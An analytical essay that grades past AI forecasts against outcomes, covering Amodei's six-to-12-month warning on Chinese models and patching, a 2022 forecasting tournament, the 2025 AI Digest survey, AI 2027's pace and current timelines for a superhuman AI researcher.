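Amodei's forecast about Chinese models can come out right or wrong depending on when the clock starts. These are the times until Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October:

| Start | Months | Against a forecast of six to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, Anthropic's staff get an early Mythos | 8.0 | Inside |
| 7 April, Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 6.5 | Inside |
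| 5 May, Amodei speaks | 5.6 | Just too slow |
| 9 June, Anthropic releases Mythos 5 | 4.5 | Too slow |

Amodei used six to 12 months both for how far other labs were behind Anthropic and for how long there was to repair software. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* quotes him calling it "the time that we have" for repairs. But Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos for ten weeks, so a lab six to 12 months behind them would have needed only about four to ten more months to match it. A bank that planned on having six to 12 months would have had ten weeks less than it expected.

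Whether the forecast about other labs was right also depends on the starting date. GPT-5.5 came out less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but about two months after staff began using it, so it falls within the forecast window of one to three months only when counted from the start of staff use. The published comparisons don't show whether labs other than OpenAI met the forecast.

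#### How the test changes the result

The forecasts of one to two years have already failed on simulated networks. Nobody has published a result showing that a Chinese model has matched this level of exploit writing, so all the forecasts for that skill are still unresolved. Amodei's 12-month forecast ends in April or May 2027.

The slower forecasts were reasonable when people made them. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index. Followers four to seven months behind that trend would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview if they had kept to the trend's pace. Moonshot evidently moved faster than the old trend, at least on network attacks.

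When Chinese labs caught up also depends on the standard used. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, but Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, were used for such work. A 2023 prediction that Chinese labs would be irrelevant for three years was therefore badly wrong if judged by R1's release, but nearly right if judged by economically valuable use.

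Dborin's trend line looked nearly right on the Intelligence Index as it stood on 23 October, but wrong on the version rebuilt four days later. The 93 days that Raschka measured on 3 December come from a separate scale, the Progress Index.

Dborin had not trusted the line either, because most of the improvement came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most other tests the lag had grown moderately. The overall average was flat, and a forecast of no change would have put the lag at about five months in December. The measured lag was 93 days, between the two predictions.

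### Forecasts about new capabilities

#### The 2022 tournament

Few forecasts of automated research or expert-level hacking have come due, so the record on whether labs will reach disruptive capability consists mostly of forecasts about earlier steps. The best-documented early attempt is a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The participants included experts in the relevant subjects and "superforecasters", most of whom had finished a year of an American intelligence agency's forecasting tournament in the top 2% for accuracy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

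The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened. MMLU tests general knowledge, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension of long passages.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
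| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treating each figure as a single yes-or-no forecast gives an average Brier score of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Answering 50% every time would have given a better score, 0.25.

Cautious forecasts did worse on all four of these questions but better on clean energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Expecting slow change therefore seems to work well in most fields and badly in AI.

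Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well. Such a rule would have missed a jump in capability like Mythos Preview's.

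#### The 2025 survey

People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly junior and found the survey mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. They expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

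| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
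| Americans who name computers or technological advances as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, a test of hacking, where they expected a gain of 27 points and models gained 47. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Some respondents went by how hard the test felt instead of extending the trend in scores. Many also thought labs would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, but sixteen months after the survey opened, Anthropic centred a worldwide announcement on its hacking results.

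Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is about the same as answering 50% each time. Respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

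A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category in April. A forecast that a company must resolve under its own rules can become unresolvable if the company changes them. Forecasts about Anthropic's threshold for automated research carry the same risk.

#### How fast *AI 2027* ran

The AI Futures Project gave each numerical prediction in *AI 2027* a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 it put the overall pace at about 0.65. The scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

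The authors got 0.65 by averaging the predictions by category, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. The mean of the individual predictions is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The authors were grading their own work, although they chose the less flattering number. They had also presented the scenario as faster than their median expectation, so 0.65 is a smaller miss than it seems.

### Whether forecasts run slow on tests and fast on effects

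Settled forecasts support only part of the common view that people underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate its effects in the world.

| Subject | Reality was faster | About right | Reality was slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | All four in the 2022 tournament; Cybench; OSWorld | RE-Bench; FrontierMath | SWE-Bench Verified, in both the survey and *AI 2027* |
| Company finances | Revenue in the survey | Revenue in *AI 2027* | OpenAI's valuation in *AI 2027* |
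| Dangerous abilities | Help with biological and other weapons | | |
| Work and public life | | Coding agents in *AI 2027* | Public concern; AI's speed-up of AI research in 2025; replacement of radiologists |

The view holds on test scores for the mixed group of 2022, but much less for the enthusiasts of 2025, who came close on most benchmarks and overshot on one. *AI 2027* overshot further on SWE-Bench Verified, predicting that models would go from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when they reached 74.5%. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the usual pattern.

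Revenue is the main exception in the other direction, as the survey's median forecast was too low. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. Respondents saw a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct base, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because the companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, faster than almost anyone expected.

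Forecasts about habits, institutions and politics have done worst. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to turn into agents and put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But he also expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, and neither arrived on the predicted scale.

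This division applies fairly well to the two-year claim, because a lab reaching a capability is a technical event. The harm or benefit that follows depends on how institutions respond, and forecasts about that deserve less trust. Hacking falls somewhere in between, because an attacker can use a model that writes exploits without waiting for an employer to reorganise around it.

### Dates that stay two years away

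Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, is the sharpest critic of short forecasts among these sources. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), Ding recalls hearing since 2017 that human-level AI was two years away. In January 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. By May 2026, Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China was about 2028. Ding reads this as the date moving back one or two years in 16 months.

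The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic's paper describes two possible worlds in 2028 without saying that the technology arrives that year, and Amodei's earlier window has a year left to run. Elon Musk, however, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that did not happen.

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026, and only one, a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Besides Musk's and Altman's, the misses were Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists and Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025. The share at Anthropic itself was about 80% the following year. The low success rate is unsurprising because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions.

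The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its one-year forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The forecasts came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48% is good for predictions of their difficulty.

The repeated failure of past two-year forecasts is weaker evidence against the next one than it seems. Consider two hypothetical forecasters who, every December from 2017 to 2026, estimate the chance that human-level AI will arrive within two years. One always says 50% and the other always says 5%. If it arrives in late 2027, only the last two forecasts cover the arrival. The first forecaster's average Brier score is then 0.25 and the second's is 0.18, which is better, even though the second gave almost no warning of the only event that mattered. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the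 second forecaster's average is close to zero, but the sceptic's record up to now would be equally good in both cases.

#### Who gains from a short forecast

Ding argues that Anthropic uses urgency for its own purposes, because a brief window makes strict chip controls look essential. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of those controls, such as pushing China to build its own chip industry, matter more. In 2023 the company was raising money, which gave it a different reason to forecast a lasting lead. When Amodei warned bankers in May 2026 that they had six to 12 months, Anthropic was selling AI to banks.

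A forecaster with a commercial interest can still be right. The warning to the bankers was one of the most accurate forecasts in the table. Musk's predictions about AI also promote a product he sells, and they have been much less reliable. A commercial interest is a reason to check the speaker's record, but most executives' records are too short to support much of a conclusion.

A fast AI transition would also count against the position of sceptics such as Ding, whose book argues that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. One reader replied that Ding gives too little thought to whether AI might speed up its own development.

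Survey organisers choose who takes part, which can matter as much as money. The AI Digest survey drew people who expected a great deal from AI. But within that group, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected them later.

### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project has published the boldest current forecast with a published method. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

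Their forecasts have changed a lot. During 2025, their expected dates got later. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, and Kokotajlo gave a superhuman researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. The move to 2027 came less than three months later.

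METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. They say the model was wrong and offer only tentative explanations. In February they thought AI's contribution to research was behind the *AI 2027* schedule, but by November they thought the overall acceleration was five months ahead of it.

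They checked the new date by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

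All but the last of these dates fall before April 2028. The methods draw on overlapping evidence from one company, some of it staff opinion, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. If Anthropic's figures are exaggerated, most of the dates are too early. But the three simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration as AI improves, which would make their dates earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts and superforecasters expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Under the demanding definition used, a system on sale must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every desk occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast date is when most of the panel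 will agree that this has happened, which could be some time after it does.

The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, just after the Mythos announcement and well before METR's study, so its forecast is already old for this field. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, on which electricity is an 8, the superforecasters' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, which brought it closer to the experts', as one might expect after the tournament results.

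The two groups are forecasting different events. A lab could automate its own research in 2027 and still have nothing on sale that outperforms lawyers, accountants and managers at their jobs. The AI Futures Project's milestone is closer to the arrival claim, which counts private models. But the different definitions don't explain a gap of more than 20 years. The groups mainly disagree about whether AI that is good at AI research will quickly become good at everything else, and no forecast on that question has been resolved.

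We can't tell from past accuracy which forecasters to believe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views about risks over the rest of the century. The panel's superforecasters belong to a group with a record of underestimating AI, which is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but progress later went faster than the project expected.

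Forecasters disagree less about catch-up. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview on a broad index by March 2027, while Anthropic thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead to 12–24 months. Neither estimate covers theft, but Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself, if an American company trained one soon.

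These forecasts depend on politics, which forecasters have predicted badly. *AI 2027* expected China to merge its labs and computing power by mid-2026, but Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. At the end of November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed two reports from The Verge, that Nvidia had stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its rules, and that some of Nvidia's most powerful chips had turned up in Chinese data centres anyway.
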